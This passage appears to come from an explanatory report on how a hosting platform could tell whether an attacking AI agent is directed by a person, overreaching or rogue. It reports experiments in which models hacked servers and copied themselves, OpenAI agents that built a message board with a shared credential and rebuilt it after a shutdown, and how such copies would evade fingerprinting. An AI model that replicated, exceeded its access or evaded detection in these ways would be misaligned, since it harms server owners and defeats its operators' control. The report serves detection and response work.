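In a separate test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy.

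The targets were much easier than most real ones. The researchers built each with one simple flaw and no defensive software, and stored the login details where an intruder could find them. They also provided suitable graphics chips and set up each server so that the address in the prompt led to the next target. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle, but they did not test this.

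The prompt in the experiment told the agents to make copies, so the result shows that models can replicate, but not that they will try to without instructions. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, describes the result as closer to "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is malicious software that spreads by itself). Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which the AI Security Institute said it had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication, even as the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% in two years.

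A rogue AI can also start with a person who releases it deliberately. Hyperdimensional reports that its author has met people who say they intend to release self-sovereign agents. If someone did so and gave up any means of stopping the agents, they would have no operator, but an identifiable person would still be responsible for the release.

Copies like Palisade's would be very hard to find by their fingerprints. They use the public weights, so they match every lawful deployment of the same model. If ten of the 3,000 Qwen deployments on the platform were such copies, the model test would flag nine or ten of them along with about 2,980 others.

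The configuration is more useful, because each copy in the chain received the same harness and prompt. But the harness was public and the researchers published their prompts and code, so another laboratory repeating the work would match too. Copies could also look different on disk, because agents in the experiments chose different file locations and startup scripts each time.

### Evidence of who is in control

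Records of control are more useful than output for separating the hypotheses.

| Record | Directed agent | Overreaching agent | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for the machine | A person pays or uses a stolen account | The operator pays as usual | The agent pays, or uses a machine whose owner doesn't know about it |
| Logins and replies | A person logs in, perhaps under a false name | Staff log in and answer the provider | Nobody logs in, and any replies come from the agent |
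| Shared memory and credentials | Shared among one person's machines | Shared within one organisation | Shared among machines with unrelated owners |
| After the known operator stops it | Activity ends, unless someone else is in charge | Activity ends once staff have found every run | Activity continues elsewhere |

Each of these signs of a rogue AI can have an innocent explanation. For example, if the rent for a server comes from a cryptocurrency wallet whose key is stored on that server, that is some evidence that the agent funds itself. But a company could have given a purchasing agent a wallet with a spending limit and kept another copy of the key. Examining the server can't prove that no person has a copy.

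A payment from a real person doesn't rule out a rogue AI either. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, points out in Gulf News that the people paying for a machine might not know an AI is using it.

If nobody logs in or answers the provider's emails, the deployment may just be an old project that its owner has forgotten. The owner might also be ill, or might have changed email address. Criminals ignore emails too, so silence does little to distinguish a rogue AI from a hidden operator. Suppose an investigator starts with these invented figures:

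| Hypothesis | Chance before | Chance of no reply | Chance after no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed agent | 90% | 70% | 96.8% |
| Overreaching agent | 9.9% | 20% | 3.0% |
| Rogue AI | 0.1% | 95% | 0.15% |

Each figure in the final column is the product of the other two figures in its row, divided by the sum of the three products. Silence makes an overreaching agent much less likely, because the organisation running it would usually respond. A rogue AI becomes slightly more likely but remains very improbable. A reply is also weak evidence, since an agent can write emails. The provider can learn more by asking the customer to join a video call or log in with a physical security key.

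Shared memory or credentials can show that several deployments are connected, but ordinary fleets of agents share both. OpenAI had deliberately given its agents one shared credential for downloading software, and they used it to build their message board without needing to exploit any flaw. A company might also start a hundred servers from one saved disk image. The connection is more suspicious when the machines belong to unrelated customers and logs show that a copy arrived through a stolen login.

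Activity that continues after the known operator stops the agent is potentially the strongest sign of a rogue AI, but the operator may have restarted the agent or missed part of it. On 5 July, OpenAI took its compromised software server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI itself resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board. An outsider who knew only about the server shutdown and the renewed activity might have inferred that the agents were beyond the company's control.

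In a better test, the operator would stop every run and cancel every key, and the hosting companies would confirm this from their own logs. If an agent then appeared on an unrelated customer's machine and could continue a private conversation from before the shutdown, the case for a rogue AI would be much stronger. But someone might have stolen the agent's memory files and started a copy, so the investigator would need to check how the new copy got there and who paid for it.

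### Matching the action to the evidence

The platform has reason to suspend a deployment that is attacking someone whether a hidden criminal or a rogue AI is behind it, so it doesn't have to settle which before it acts. The first question is how well the evidence ties the attack to that deployment.

A model match justifies looking further. The platform can preserve its logs, run a configuration test and check whether any matching deployment has had contact with the victim. It should not treat the customers who run that model as suspects, because running a popular model is lawful and common.

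A configuration match justifies asking other providers for records. They may have seen the same agent under a different account, and they can at least save their logs from automatic deletion. Access to customers' names should still require a legal basis, since the match could come from a popular harness with default settings.

Records that link a server to the activity, such as the stolen login on the woman's server, justify suspension with a right of appeal. The platform should preserve the server's disk and memory, because the agent's notes or keys may exist nowhere else. It should also tell the customer what it found and have someone who did not make the original decision hear any appeal. In the worked example, about one in 290 suspensions based on evidence this strong would affect a deployment that wasn't involved. The woman could also show that a stranger had been using her server.

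The figures from the example show what happens if the platform suspends deployments on weaker evidence:

| The platform suspends every deployment that | Uninvolved deployments suspended | Chance of suspending the source |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the model test | 2,989 | 95% |
| Passes the model and configuration tests | About 150 | 86% |
| Passes both tests and has the stolen login | 0.0015 | 43% |

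Acting on all 2,990 model matches would suspend 2,989 uninvolved deployments. A perfect test would raise that number to 2,999 because it would match every Qwen user on the platform.

Waiting for the login also lowers the chance of suspending the source to 43%, because either test or the search may miss it. A platform that requires linking records will therefore sometimes leave an attacker running.

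The right steps around the time of the suspension differ across the three hypotheses. If an organisation's agent has probably overreached, calling the organisation is often the quickest way to stop it, since staff can shut down runs that the platform can't see. If the operator is a criminal, the same call could prompt them to delete evidence, so the platform should preserve the records before calling. If copies may be spreading without an operator, stopping one won't stop the others, so hosting companies would need to compare records and, where they can, suspend the linked copies together.

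### Acting earlier when copies may be spreading

The case for acting before the evidence is complete rests on the cost of delay. Let H be the harm prevented by stopping the source one day earlier, and c the cost of suspending one uninvolved deployment for a day. Suspending every model match is worthwhile only if:

0.95 × H > 2,989 × c

The harm the action prevents, H, must therefore be more than about 3,150 times c, the cost of a day's suspension to an average customer. If c is $100 (an invented figure), H must be more than about $315,000. For deployments that pass both tests, H must be more than about 175 times c, or about $17,500.

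A single agent demanding refunds is unlikely to justify the first of these. A spreading agent might, because new copies add to the harm each day. In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In a Palisade simulator, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), IBTimes UK reports. If he is right, waiting a week for a court order could leave investigators far too late.

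Nobody has measured how fast copies would spread outside a laboratory. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weakly defended targets, and Palisade presents its result as an upper limit. If the number of copies doubles every d hours, one copy becomes 2^(t/d) copies after t hours. Reaching 13,000 copies in 12 hours means doubling about every 53 minutes. If each copy needed a day to find a suitable machine and break into it, one copy would become only about 1.4 in the same 12 hours, and waiting for better evidence would be much less risky.

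The need for computing power also limits how far a model can spread. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in Gulf News that very few facilities can host the most capable models. This is a good reason to doubt that a leading laboratory's model could copy itself everywhere. The argument is weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single A100 chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, although a smaller model is also likely to be a less capable attacker.

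Suspending every Qwen deployment on one platform would not stop copies on other platforms, and it could cut off people who are using Qwen to fight the attack. Hugging Face's staff, for example, could have lost the open-weight model they were using to analyse the July intrusion if the attacker had used the same one.

Early action is easier to justify when it responds to evidence of spreading and is easy to reverse. If logs show a copy arriving on a second customer's machine through a stolen login, the platform can immediately cancel that login everywhere and suspend both machines. For the 150 or so deployments that pass both tests, it could block new outgoing remote logins and very large file transfers for a few hours while staff search for the login. Most customers could keep working, and it would be harder for a copy to move to another machine before the search was finished.
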